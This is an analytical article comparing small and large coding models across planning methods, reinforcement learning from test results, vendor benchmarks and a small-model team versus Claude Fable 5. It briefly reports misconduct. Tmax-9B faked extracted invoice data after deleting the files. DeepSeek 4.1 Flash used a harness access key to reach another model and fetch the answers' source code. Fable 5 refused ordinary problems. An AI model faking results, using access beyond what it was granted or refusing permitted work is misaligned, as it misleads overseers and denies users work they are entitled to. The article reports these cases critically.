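In PaT ("planning after trial"), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first writes several programs, and the system runs them on about seven tests it has generated. If a program passes them all, the task ends without using the larger model. If every program fails, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model divides the problem into smaller functions and writes the main function that connects them. The 8B model then writes each smaller function using the same procedure, and the system tests the combined program. If a new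 plan does not increase the number of tests passed, the system stops.

The table shows average success rates on HumanEval, MBPP, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Costs are based on market prices and are shown as a fraction of the cost when the 32B model does both jobs. The costs of the single attempts are calculated from ratios that Yoon and colleagues report separately.

| Model that writes the code | Model that plans after a failure | Success rate (%) | Relative cost |
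|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, one attempt | none | 77.6 | 0.05 |
| 32B, one attempt | none | 83.4 | 0.20 |
| 8B | 8B | 85.6 | 0.25 |
| 8B | 32B | 87.4 | 0.31 |
| 32B | 32B | 88.4 | 1.00 |

The mixed pair came within one point of the 32B model running the whole procedure, at 69% lower cost. Running the whole procedure with the 32B model costs about five times as much as asking it for one program. Compared with that single attempt, the mixed pair was 4 points more accurate and cost about 1.6 times as much.

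Most of the improvement came without the larger model. The 8B model gained 8 points over its single attempt when it did its own planning, and using the 32B model as the planner added just under 2 more. The 4B model scored 83.1% when it did its own planning, almost level with a single attempt by the 32B model, and cost about 30% less. Neither result relied on the hidden tests to choose a program.

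Extra attempts alone would not have produced this result. When the 8B model wrote five programs and the system picked one without any planning, the score was 77.8%, hardly better than with one attempt. The CodeT method, which uses generated tests to choose among programs, raised it to 80.0%.

The mixed pair has only been tested on these short, fairly easy problems, where the small model rarely needs a plan. Yoon and colleagues also ran PaT on harder contest problems, with each model planning for itself. The 8B model's score rose from 27.2% to 37.8%, above the 32B model's score from a single attempt (30.8%) but below its score with planning (43.0%). The 8B model solved none of the hardest problems, with or without a plan, and the 32B model solved fewer than 2% of them.

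## Small models trained on test results

Plans and instructions have to be in the prompt every time someone uses the model, while training on test results changes the model's weights. Several small models trained this way have beaten larger ones that had less of this training. But large models can also be trained on test results, and they usually stay ahead when they are.

### One training step

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, describe how they trained Tmax-9B, the terminal model that reached 84% coverage on TBLite in Suvarna and colleagues' experiment. They used reinforcement learning from test results, and each training step goes roughly like this:

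1. The system picks eight tasks, and the model attempts each of them 32 times. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
2. The computer runs the task's tests after each attempt and turns the result into a reward, such as 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail.
3. The system works out the average reward for the 32 attempts at a task and subtracts it from the reward for each attempt. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
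4. If all 32 attempts at a task earned the same reward, the system drops the task and samples another.
5. The system adjusts the weights slightly. Tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

If a task has n attempts and attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

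Suppose the task is to split a restaurant bill into whole cents, and 8 of the 32 programs pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct program has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If only one program passes, its advantage is about 0.97, so a rare success has a strong effect on the weights. If 31 pass, each has an advantage of only 0.03, because the model has little left to learn from that task.

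The reward is much less informative than a reviewer's comment because it is one number for an attempt that may contain dozens of commands, and it does not show which command was the mistake. Training compensates by using many attempts. Useful commands appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the model gradually becomes more likely to use them.

Tmax-9B's full training run had 500 steps, or at least 128,000 attempts. Runs like this took one to two days on eight servers, and Ivison and colleagues estimate that renting the sealed-off environments for the attempts would cost about $3,150. The developer pays for training once, while someone using repeated sampling pays for extra attempts on every task.

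Running the trained model can still take more computation than running the original. Each token takes the same amount, but the trained model may write more tokens. Ivison and colleagues found that the model's replies and tool calls grew longer over the first 150 training steps, while its performance improved.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. Every attempt failed on about 40% of the tasks that Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model tried during training. Repeated sampling also doesn't help when every attempt fails.

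Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, deals with this by having each model write its own training tasks and rewarding it for good ones. The reward for a task is the product of three scores, which measure whether the task is valid and testable, whether it differs from earlier tasks, and whether it has the right difficulty. The difficulty score is

$$D = e^{-(p-0.2)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where p is the share of attempts that succeed and σ determines how quickly the score falls away from its peak. The score is highest when one attempt in five succeeds. As the model improves, it solves the same task more often and the task earns less, so the model has to write harder ones.

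Larger models contributed to Tmax-9B's training. Ivison and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol to repair them. They also tried having Qwen3.5-9B, the model that became Tmax-9B, write and repair about 3,100 tasks for itself without those models. Training on these tasks raised its TBLite score from 49.4% to 62.0%, compared with 65.6% after training on the full set of 13,565 tasks.

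About three-quarters of the gain therefore did not require a stronger model. Ivison and colleagues suggest that creating a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku puzzle.

### The same training at four sizes

Ivison and colleagues applied their method to four sizes of Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over three trials.

| | TBLite, before | TBLite, after | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before | Terminal-Bench 2.1, after |
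|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 7.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 33.6 | 54.3 | 15.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 49.4 | 65.6 | 20.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 74.2 | 77.4 | 43.6 | 43.9 |

The trained 4B model scored 5 points higher than the untrained 9B model on one benchmark and 4 points higher on the other. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain either lead on its own. The trained 9B model remained well behind the untrained 27B model. When both models were trained, the larger one always scored higher.

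The 27B model hardly gained. It belongs to a newer series than the other three, and Ivison and colleagues think its maker had already made most of the available improvements. Its small gain therefore may not mean that large models have little to learn from tests.

*T1* (2026) reports on a still larger model, a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen3.5 series with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 43.8% to 49.4% after it learned to imitate worked examples, then to 64.0% after reinforcement learning. The total gain of 20 points is more than twice the 9B model's gain on the same benchmark.

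The best training tasks may depend on a model's size. The 9B model scored 29.6% after training on the Tmax tasks and 27.3% after training on RST, a set of about 37,500 terminal tasks. The 122B model scored 47.2% after reinforcement learning on a version of the Tmax tasks and 59.9% after training on RST. The Tmax tasks may have been too easy for the larger model, although the two studies also used different training methods.

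Ivison and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps and reported the version that scored best on TBLite, so its TBLite score may be partly due to luck. Most of the gain is real, though. In a later test by Suvarna and colleagues, training had added 13 points on TBLite, down from the 16 first reported, and 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 9.

The training also helped outside the terminal benchmarks. The 9B model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. Its score on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because the model had learned to use the terminal for geometry.

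On TBLite, Tmax-9B scored 8 to 14 points higher than the untrained model with each of three harnesses not used in training. But the choice of harness could matter more than the training. With OpenHands, Tmax-9B scored 42.7%, which was lower than the untrained model's score with the harness used in training.

Ivison and colleagues also compared Tmax-9B with much larger models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It solved 33.0% of the tasks, compared with 31.0% for LiberCoder, a 235-billion-parameter model also trained in command-line work, and 18.7% for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. However, Qwen3.5-9B had already beaten GPT-OSS before the Tmax training, with 21.0%.

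The models also weren't all tested in the same harness, because the larger models' scores come from their developers or a public leaderboard. Some large models still scored much higher, including the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 with 52.4%.

### When tests reward wrong programs

If the tests accept a wrong program during training, the model becomes more likely to write that kind of program again. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this could happen and whether better tests led to a better model.

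The research used contest problems, where a program must be fast as well as correct. In one problem, the program must find the total distance from every point in a branching tree to its root. A simple program can walk from each point to the root and add up the steps. This is quick on most random trees because they are shallow, but far too slow if the tree is one long chain. The slow program would therefore pass tests made only from random trees.

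To catch such cases, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe plausible but flawed solutions and write small programs that generate inputs that make those solutions fail. They took the expected outputs from correct programs written by people. The resulting test collection, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems and cost about $0.23 per problem to generate.

He and colleagues then found that, on the hardest problems, only 18% of the Qwen2.5-Coder 7B programs that passed the tests from TACO, an older collection, were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed HardTests. If a model like this trained on those problems with TACO's tests, more than four-fifths of its rewards would be for incorrect programs.

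For programs written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, the figures were 63% and 82%. Weak tests are therefore a bigger problem for weak models in training, as they are in selection.

To measure the effect on training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with each collection's tests. They then tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, with these results in per cent:

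| | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The weaker tests lowered pass@1 and the better ones raised it, but the changes were only one or two problems out of 105 and could easily be due to chance. The rise in pass@10 with HardTests is better evidence, since it means the model solved nine more problems in at least one of ten attempts, but the experiment had only one training run for each set of tests.

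Ivison and colleagues found a clearer benefit from better tests. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 76% of their original 14,601 tasks as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11% as leaving the answer where the agent could find it. Training on the original tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B's TBLite score by 10 points, compared with 16 points for training after the tasks were repaired.

Even after training on the repaired tasks, Tmax-9B sometimes tried to cheat. In one Terminal-Bench task, it had to extract data from a set of invoices but accidentally deleted them. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results itself instead of extracting them. The work failed the benchmark's tests, but it might have passed weaker ones. In a brief check, Ivison and colleagues found one other clear case, which also scored zero.

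### SWE-2 Flash and models up to ten times its size

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released SWE-2 Flash in November 2026. It has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, so it is small only compared with its rivals. Cognition built it from Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines.

*Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (Cognition, 2026) compares SWE-2 Flash with Muse Spark Open, which is about three times its size, and with Cognition's own SWE-2, which is ten times its size. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3, another company's model. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) gives Kimi K3's scores on four of the same benchmarks. The table combines both sets of results, in per cent.

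| | Inkling-Small (276B) | SWE-2 Flash (276B) | Muse Spark Open (816B) | Kimi K3 (2.8T) | SWE-2 (2.8T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 6.2 | – | 23.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 24.5 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.7 | 89.2 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
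| SWE-Atlas QA | 27.4 | 50.0 | 54.0 | – | 56.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks | 56.5 | 89.9 | 82.4 | – | 90.6 |
| ExploitBench | 11.3 | 34.8 | – | – | 36.1 |

SWE-2 Flash beat the model three times its size on five of seven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on one. It also came within two points of Kimi K3 on three of four benchmarks, although Kimi K3 has ten times as many parameters and its developer had already trained it extensively on coding with reinforcement learning.

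When Cognition trained both a large model, SWE-2, and a small one, SWE-2 Flash, the large one was usually ahead again. The two tied on FrontierCode 2.0, and SWE-2 won on the other seven benchmarks by margins from less than 1 point to 13. SWE-2 Flash costs a fifth as much and runs about three times as fast, so it may still be the better choice for many tasks.

Training on test results accounts for an unknown share of SWE-2 Flash's improvement over Inkling-Small. Before reinforcement learning, Cognition also trained the model on a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other text, and it has not published scores from between the two stages. SWE-2, which gained 4 to 6 points over Kimi K3 on the four benchmarks, gives a better idea of what reinforcement learning adds to a strong model.

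That training was also meant to make SWE-2 cheaper to use. Each attempt scored 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty that grew with its cost. The penalty counters the tendency of trained models to write more, because a cheap solution scores higher than one found through a long search.

All the scores in the table come from Cognition's announcements, and Cognition also owns FrontierCode. This matters when comparing SWE-2 Flash with GLM 5.3 Flash, which is a similar size (320 billion parameters). SWE-2 Flash led by 10 and 14 points on the two versions of FrontierCode. On the other six benchmarks, it never led by more than 5 points, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 20.0% to GLM 5.3 Flash's 41.8%.

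A company can train a model for the kind of work its own benchmark measures without copying any of the tasks. The results on other organisations' benchmarks are therefore better evidence of general coding ability, although Cognition reported those results too.

### A nine-billion-parameter model against two of about thirty billion

In August 2026, Ornith described its 9-billion-parameter model, Ornith-1.5-9B, as substantially better than Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The full results it published with the model support the first comparison much better than the second. The table shows the coding benchmark scores in per cent.

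| | Qwen3.5-9B | Ornith-1.5-9B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus-2 harness | 21.3 | 46.2 | 42.1 | 52.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Code harness | 18.9 | 47.0 | – | 49.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.2 | 70.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 31.3 | 47.5 | 35.7 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 39.7 | 54.4 | 51.7 | 67.2 |
| NL2Repo | 16.2 | 32.4 | 15.5 | 29.4 |
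| SWE-Atlas QA | 9.2 | 20.6 | – | 15.5 |

Ornith-1.5-9B beat Gemma 4 31B in all five comparisons where both have scores. Gemma is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token, so it needs more than three times as much computation per token as Ornith. Qwen3.5-9B, the model Ornith was trained from, was already slightly ahead of Gemma on SWE-bench Verified and NL2Repo, so part of Ornith's advantage probably comes from starting with a good small model.

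Ornith-1.5-9B lost to Qwen3.6-35B on five of the seven rows. It is unclear which of the two counts as the small model. Qwen3.6-35B needs more memory, but it is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters, so it does about a third as much arithmetic per token.

Ornith-1.5-35B, a larger model in the same series, also has about 3 billion active parameters. It scored 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified, beating the 9B model by more than 20 points on the first and 8 on the second. The model with more total parameters did better even though it used less arithmetic per token.

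As with SWE-2 Flash, test results were only part of the training. Ornith built the previous version from existing Qwen and Gemma models and trained it further on text before the reinforcement learning. Ornith measured the scores itself, averaging over five runs, but others developed most of the benchmarks.

The score Ornith reports for Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 21.3%, may be somewhat low. Luo and colleagues measured 26.6% for the same model with the same harness. With their score as the baseline, the improvement would be about 20 points instead of 25, which is still large.

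### Learning from transcripts instead of tests

A model can also learn to code from records of other agents' work. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) trained very small models on 1.76 million transcripts of coding agents and other tool use. The models started from random weights, with no ordinary pre-training on books or web pages. They learned to predict the transcripts' text, including commands and edits, and no tests graded their attempts.

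Chai tried a standard recipe and an improved one with a different model design and way of dividing text into tokens. The models attempted 91 of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks, once each. The sizes in the table leave out the weights that represent the vocabulary, which make up more than half of the smallest model.

| Size | Tasks solved, standard recipe | Tasks solved, improved recipe |
|---|---|---|
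| 23 million | 0 | 3 |
| 341 million | 15 | 23 |
| 905 million | 25 | 34 |

The 341-million-parameter model trained with the improved recipe solved almost as many tasks as a model more than two and a half times its size trained with the standard recipe. When both models were trained with the improved recipe, the larger one solved 11 more tasks. At least three models from an earlier experiment had solved each of the 91 tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on harder problems.

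Chai describes the method as having no teacher, meaning that no larger model guided the training directly. But the transcripts came from harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenHands, which need a language model to choose the commands. Models much larger than 341 million parameters almost certainly generated most of the transcripts, so the small model benefited from their output.

Imitation can also make a good small model worse. When Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on transcripts from Qwen3.6 27B, its average TBLite score fell from 41.9% to 35.5%, though the trials varied a lot. The same transcripts raised the score of the older and much weaker Qwen3 8B from 7.3% to 11.5%.

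Qwen3-4B showed a similar effect when He and colleagues trained it on its own programs, using HardTests to choose one correct program for each of about 5,000 problems. Its success rate on the first attempt (pass@1) fell from 38.5% to 36.0%, but its pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 60.0%. Training it on incorrect programs lowered both scores, so the tests did help to choose better examples.

### A test by the Ruby on Rails team

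Developers choose which results to announce, so independent tests are a useful check. The team behind Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, runs a leaderboard of coding agents. Each agent gets three attempts at each of 21 small tasks in an existing application, and an attempt succeeds if it passes hidden tests. Every model uses the same simple harness.

The leaderboard includes Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that can run on a home computer, but not SWE-2 Flash, Tmax-9B or Ornith-1.5-9B. In the September 2026 results in *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts (92%) and Qwen3.8-27B in 48 (76%).

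Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than some much larger models, including GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters), which scored 67%, and Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 70%. This comparison is better evidence than a developer's own table because the models had the same tools and number of attempts, and nobody used the hidden tests to pick a successful attempt. But Ruby on Rails (2026) reports about 5 points of noise either way in the scores, so the lead over Sonnet 5 may be due to chance.

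The small model also took much longer. In an earlier post in the series, Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported that Qwen3.8-27B took a median of 27 minutes per attempt, 1.7 times as long as the next-slowest model, and that they raised the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes to accommodate it. Fable 5.1 took a median of 5.4 minutes. The results therefore show how Qwen3.8-27B performs with the same tools as a larger model when it is allowed more time.

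A model could also pass the tests without good knowledge of Rails. Each task has a Rails feature that an ideal solution would use, but a program that does the same job another way can still pass. Qwen3.8-27B came up with the feature without prompting in 8% of its attempts, the lowest rate of any model tested by then, compared with 41% for Fable 5.1. Code that rebuilds an existing feature can work well but leaves more for people to maintain.

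The leaderboard cannot show how much of Qwen3.8-27B's score comes from training on test results. Measuring this would require testing a version of the same model without that training, as Ivison and colleagues did with their own model.

Small tasks may also hide differences between models. Later in September, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) published results for 11 models on 20 larger tasks, each of which involved adding a new feature to a different application. Fable 5.1 solved 32% and Kimi K3 solved 13%, though they had been only two points apart on the small tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 53%. Qwen3.8-27B was not tested, so its gap to Fable 5.1 on larger tasks could be wider than 16 points.

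One of the cheaper models, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, at first seemed to solve 37% of the larger tasks, enough for second place. But it had found the access key the harness used to connect to DeepSeek and used it to call another model with web search, which fetched the application's source code from GitHub. When Kryukov and colleagues put the key out of reach and reran the test, the score fell to 17%.

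## Whether the comparison is fair: five 27-billion-parameter models against Claude Fable 5

In August 2026, researchers at the investment firm Persis Capital reported that a team of small models could match Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, on hard programming problems. Every member of the team was Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. The team did far better than a single call to Qwen. But in the comparison with Fable 5, the team had several calls, shared notes and test results, while Fable 5 had one call and no tests. The difference between the team's score and Fable 5's is also too small to distinguish from chance.

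### How one model becomes a team

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Self-Orchestration with Ledger-Based Control for Improved LLM Coding Performance*, divide the work between a manager and a series of workers. Each is a new call to the same model, with no memory of earlier calls. They communicate only through shared files, which hold the problem, a plan, a task list, notes and the current program. The model needs no extra training. For each problem, the method works as follows:

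1. The manager reads the problem and writes a short strategy and three to six tasks.
2. The first worker writes no code. It identifies the main difficulty and lists possible approaches and pitfalls in the notes.
3. The manager updates the task list and either chooses the next task or declares the problem solved.
4. A new worker does that one task, rewrites the program and adds to the notes.
5. The computer runs the program on the sample tests that come with the problem. If one fails, the manager sees the failing case and has to continue, even if it had declared the problem solved.
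6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to ten times. If the manager has still not approved a program, a last worker writes the final answer.

The number five comes from the method's name, GVS5H, which stands for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans" according to *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog. The method doesn't use a fixed set of five models. It called Qwen3.8-27B about six and a half times per problem on average, one call after another, so one copy of the model is enough.

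The method helps most when a single call gets stuck in its reasoning. On a problem about the shortest route through a network, one Qwen call found the right idea but spent all its 250,000 tokens checking it and never wrote a program. The team put the same idea in its plan, and a worker turned it into code. In another single call, Qwen repeated one line of reasoning 7,743 times.

Planning can also do harm. On one problem, the older Qwen3.6-35B wrote a correct, fast program in a single call. The team came up with the same technique but rejected it as too complex, then wrote a program that was slow and wrong.

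### Two versions of the result

Most news reports give 92.4% for the Qwen team and 90.4% for Fable 5. Blanco takes these figures from the paper, which the researchers revised in September. An earlier version gives 86.4% and 87.4%, which puts Fable 5 ahead. Both versions use the same problem set, the 100 latest hard problems in the sixth release of LiveCodeBench.

The scores changed because the researchers corrected the program that grades the answers. In the earlier version, Gao and colleagues describe one of the grader's faults, which affected programs that read their input line by line with a particular Python command. If the first line of the input is "3" and the second is "10 20 30", the command should return "3" and then "10 20 30". The grader supplied "3" both times, so correct programs gave wrong answers.

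The fault affected some models more than others. Of the programs that used this command, 97% were marked wrong, compared with 20% of the rest. Fable 5's programs never used it, so correcting the fault could raise only the other models' scores. A model's score therefore depended partly on how its programs read input, which has little to do with solving the problem.

The grader may still make mistakes. The 6.5% false-positive rate from an earlier sample of LiveCodeBench programs is more than three times the gap between the two models.

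Reports also differ on whether the five Qwen models matched or beat Fable 5. The title of the researchers' code page, *GVS5H* by slee-persis, uses the word "match", while the French news article *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard* uses "bat" ("beats").

### One call against a team

Fable 5 had one call per problem, and Gao and colleagues did not test a team of Fable 5 models. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in the earlier version of the paper. Each score is an average of five passes through the 100 problems, except Claude Opus 5's, which comes from one pass with a simpler form of the method.

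| | One call | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | not tested |

Qwen scored 24 points below Fable 5 when each model had one call. The method nearly closed that gap, but the table has no result for Fable 5 with similar help, so it doesn't show whether size still matters when both models have help.

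Results from the other commercial models allow a rough estimate of how much Fable 5 would gain from working in a team. The team solved 44% of the problems that a single call to Terra had failed, and failed 3% of those the single call had solved. At those rates, Fable 5 would rise from 87.4% to about 90.5%, and at the rates for Opus 5, to about 92%. Either score would again beat the Qwen team's. The true gain could be smaller, since the few problems that Fable 5 fails are probably harder than the ones Terra fails.

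Unlike some of the repair experiments, the method did not give Qwen the hidden tests, which only determined the score. It used the sample tests, which any contestant can see, to grade answers to 73 of the 100 problems, but a single call had no test results. The comparison therefore combines at least three kinds of help: planning, extra attempts and feedback.

Part of the team's gain came from a limit on length. A single Qwen call could generate at most 128,000 tokens, and 150 of the 500 attempts reached that limit. Most of these still contained a complete program in the reasoning, but 35 left no program to grade. The team solved the problem in 25 of those 35 cases, which accounts for 5 of its 23 points of improvement.

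A longer single call would not have closed the rest of the gap. When Gao and colleagues let it run to 250,000 tokens, the score rose only from 63.0% to 65.6%, and a pass cost about $9 more. That is about 0.3 points per extra dollar, compared with 0.7 for the team.

A better test would compare the team with independent attempts that cost the same in total. A pass by the Qwen team cost about as much as two and a half passes with single calls. For that money, Qwen could have written two or three separate programs for each problem, and one could have been chosen using the sample tests. Gao and colleagues did not try this, so we don't know whether the manager and the notes work better than simple repetition.

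An experiment by Tran and Kiela, cited by Gao and colleagues, gives a reason for doubt. When single models and teams had the same number of reasoning tokens, the single models did as well or better, though the task was answering questions that need several facts, not programming.

The comparison also put Fable 5 at a small disadvantage. The model refused to answer in six of its 500 attempts, all on ordinary contest problems, apparently because of its safety filters. Those refusals counted as failures and lowered its score by up to 1.2 points. They are real failures for someone who has to use the model as sold, but they don't measure its ability to program.

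### Whether two points could be luck

A score on 100 problems depends partly on which problems the benchmark contains. The standard error is the amount by which a result would typically vary with a different set of similar problems. For the difference between 92.4% and 90.4%, it is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.924 \times 0.076}{100} + \frac{0.904 \times 0.096}{100}} \approx 0.040$$

or 4 points. The two-point gap is therefore about half a standard error. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real.

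Both models attempted the same 100 problems five times each, but this calculation assumes that each model attempted a separate set of 100 problems once. Repeating the problems reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but the sample is still 100 problems.

Using the same problems helps the comparison, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. If the Qwen team solves six problems that Fable 5 fails, and Fable 5 solves four that the team fails, the gap is 2 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Even if their results differed on only two problems, both in Qwen's favour, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the gap would still be less than two standard errors.

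Gao and colleagues used a test that accounts for both models attempting the same problems. They calculated the difference between the two models' success rates on each problem, then randomly flipped the signs of these differences many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average as large as the real one. For the scores of 86.4% and 87.4%, this happened 73% of the time.

"Match" is a fair description of the scores, but the experiment is too small to rule out a modest advantage for either side. The data are compatible with a true deficit of up to 4.8 points for the Qwen team.

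The Qwen team outperformed a single Qwen call by far more than chance would explain. Across 500 attempts, the team succeeded 125 times where the single call failed, and the reverse happened only eight times.

The re-run provides much less evidence. Blanco reports that the developers of memdoor, a program for running coding agents, tried the first ten of the 100 problems five times each. On average, their version of the method solved 9.8 problems, the original version solved 9.6, and a single call to Fable 5 solved 8.0.

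The difference between 9.8 and 9.6 is one attempt out of 50. Fable 5's deficit is larger but still amounts to fewer than two problems, and a model that fails 9.6% of problems overall will fail at least two out of ten about a quarter of the time. A model will often fail all five attempts at a problem that is too hard for it, so the 50 attempts shouldn't be counted as 50 separate problems, which would make the deficit look statistically significant.

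The re-run does show that other people could make the method work on these ten problems. It says little about which model is better.

### Whether the models had seen the problems

Choosing the 100 latest problems may not exclude those that were in the training data, because the sixth release of LiveCodeBench ends with contests from April 2025. Blanco, however, describes the problems as the most recent up to August 2026, when the paper appeared.

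Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to Zeeb's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. Even the newest of the 100 problems was more than a year old by then. Contestants usually publish their solutions soon after a contest, so both Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B could have learned from solutions to these exact problems.

There is no direct evidence that the models saw these problems in training. Jain and colleagues test for this by looking for lower scores on problems newer than a model's training data, but this set probably has none that new.

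Contamination could favour either model. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, which would help Fable 5. But Qwen's developers may have trained it on more contest problems, and several calls give a model more chances to reproduce a solution it has only partly memorised.

Contamination is less likely to bias the comparison between one Qwen call and the Qwen team, since both use the same weights. It could still change the size of the gain. If Qwen could reproduce many of the answers from its training data, for example, a single call would leave fewer problems for the team to solve than it would on a new set.

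Contamination was also one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. If a small model and a large one both score well on a contaminated benchmark, their scores may not show which would do better on new code.

### What each side cost

Which side is cheaper depends on how cost is measured. The table gives the average cost per problem, calculated from the totals in the earlier version of Gao and colleagues' paper. Output tokens include the model's reasoning.

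| | Solved (%) | Output tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, one call | 63.0 | 74,000 | $0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, team | 86.4 | 186,000 | $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, team | 85.0 | 7,900 | $0.12 |
| Claude Fable 5, one call | 87.4 | 12,000 | $0.61 |

The Qwen team generated more than 15 times as many tokens as Fable 5 but cost about 15% less, because its output tokens cost $2.75 per million and Fable 5's cost $50 per million.

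Qwen3.8-27B performs about 54 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. The Qwen team used about 11 quadrillion operations (FLOPs) per problem, including those for the text it read. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size, so outsiders cannot calculate its total. But Fable 5 processed about one-sixteenth as many tokens, so it used more operations than the Qwen team only if it has more than about 420 billion active parameters.

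**Memory.** Gao and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B with 8 bits per parameter, so its weights take up about 27 gigabytes and fit on one data-centre chip. The team of models needs no more memory for weights than a single call, because every call uses the same copy.

Speed also depends on memory reads, which Sadhukhan and colleagues included in the resources needed for long answers. To generate the 1,000th token, the model must read the stored values for the previous 999, so a call of L tokens requires about L²/2 of these reads in total. A call that is twice as long needs about four times as many.

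Several short calls therefore read stored values fewer times than one long call with the same total number of tokens. A single Qwen call of 74,000 tokens makes about 2.8 billion of these reads. The team's six and a half calls average 29,000 tokens each and together make about 2.7 billion. The team therefore does two and a half times as much arithmetic as the single call, but about the same amount of reading. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all calls have the average length and leaves out their prompts.

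Agents that work one after another are slow. In the memdoor re-run, the median time was 40 minutes per problem. That would be acceptable for an overnight job, but not for someone waiting at a code editor.

On the Rails leaderboard, Fable 5 succeeded in 90% of its attempts, 14 points more than Qwen3.8-27B (Ruby on Rails, 2026). It took a median of 6.8 minutes per attempt, compared with 27 for Qwen. These tasks differ from contest problems, but the result suggests that Fable 5 keeps its lead when neither model has a special harness.

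The price of using a model includes the seller's profit as well as the cost of running it, and can change even when the model doesn't. The price for Qwen is what a third-party host charged. Someone who already owns a suitable chip might pay less, while someone who has to buy one for a few problems would pay far more.

Whether the small team cost less than Fable 5 also depends on the kind of average used. Blanco reports a median cost of $0.39 per attempt for the re-run, well below Fable 5's $0.61. But the 50 attempts cost $35.79 in total, a mean of $0.72, because a few were much more expensive than the rest. By the mean, the small team cost more. The comparison is approximate either way, because the figures for Fable 5 and the re-run come from different sets of problems.

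Hard problems also make the saving in the original experiment uncertain. The Qwen team cost $9.36 less than Fable 5 per pass through the 100 problems, and the saving was consistent from pass to pass. But the saving varied so much between problems that Gao and colleagues did not find it statistically significant when they tested it problem by problem. On a different 100 problems, the team could cost more than Fable 5.

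GPT-5.6 Terra was better value than either. A Terra team scored about one point less than the Qwen team at less than a quarter of the price. OpenAI has not published Terra's size, so it may be larger than the Qwen model even though it costs less to use. The best-value alternative to a single call to a large model may therefore be a cheaper commercial model with help, rather than a small open model.

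Such rankings can go out of date within weeks. On the Rails tasks, Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5, and its attempts cost $75 in total, compared with $146 for Fable 5. If the saving were similar on contest problems, a single call to the newer model would cost about $0.31, less than the Qwen team's $0.52.

### Size, age and training

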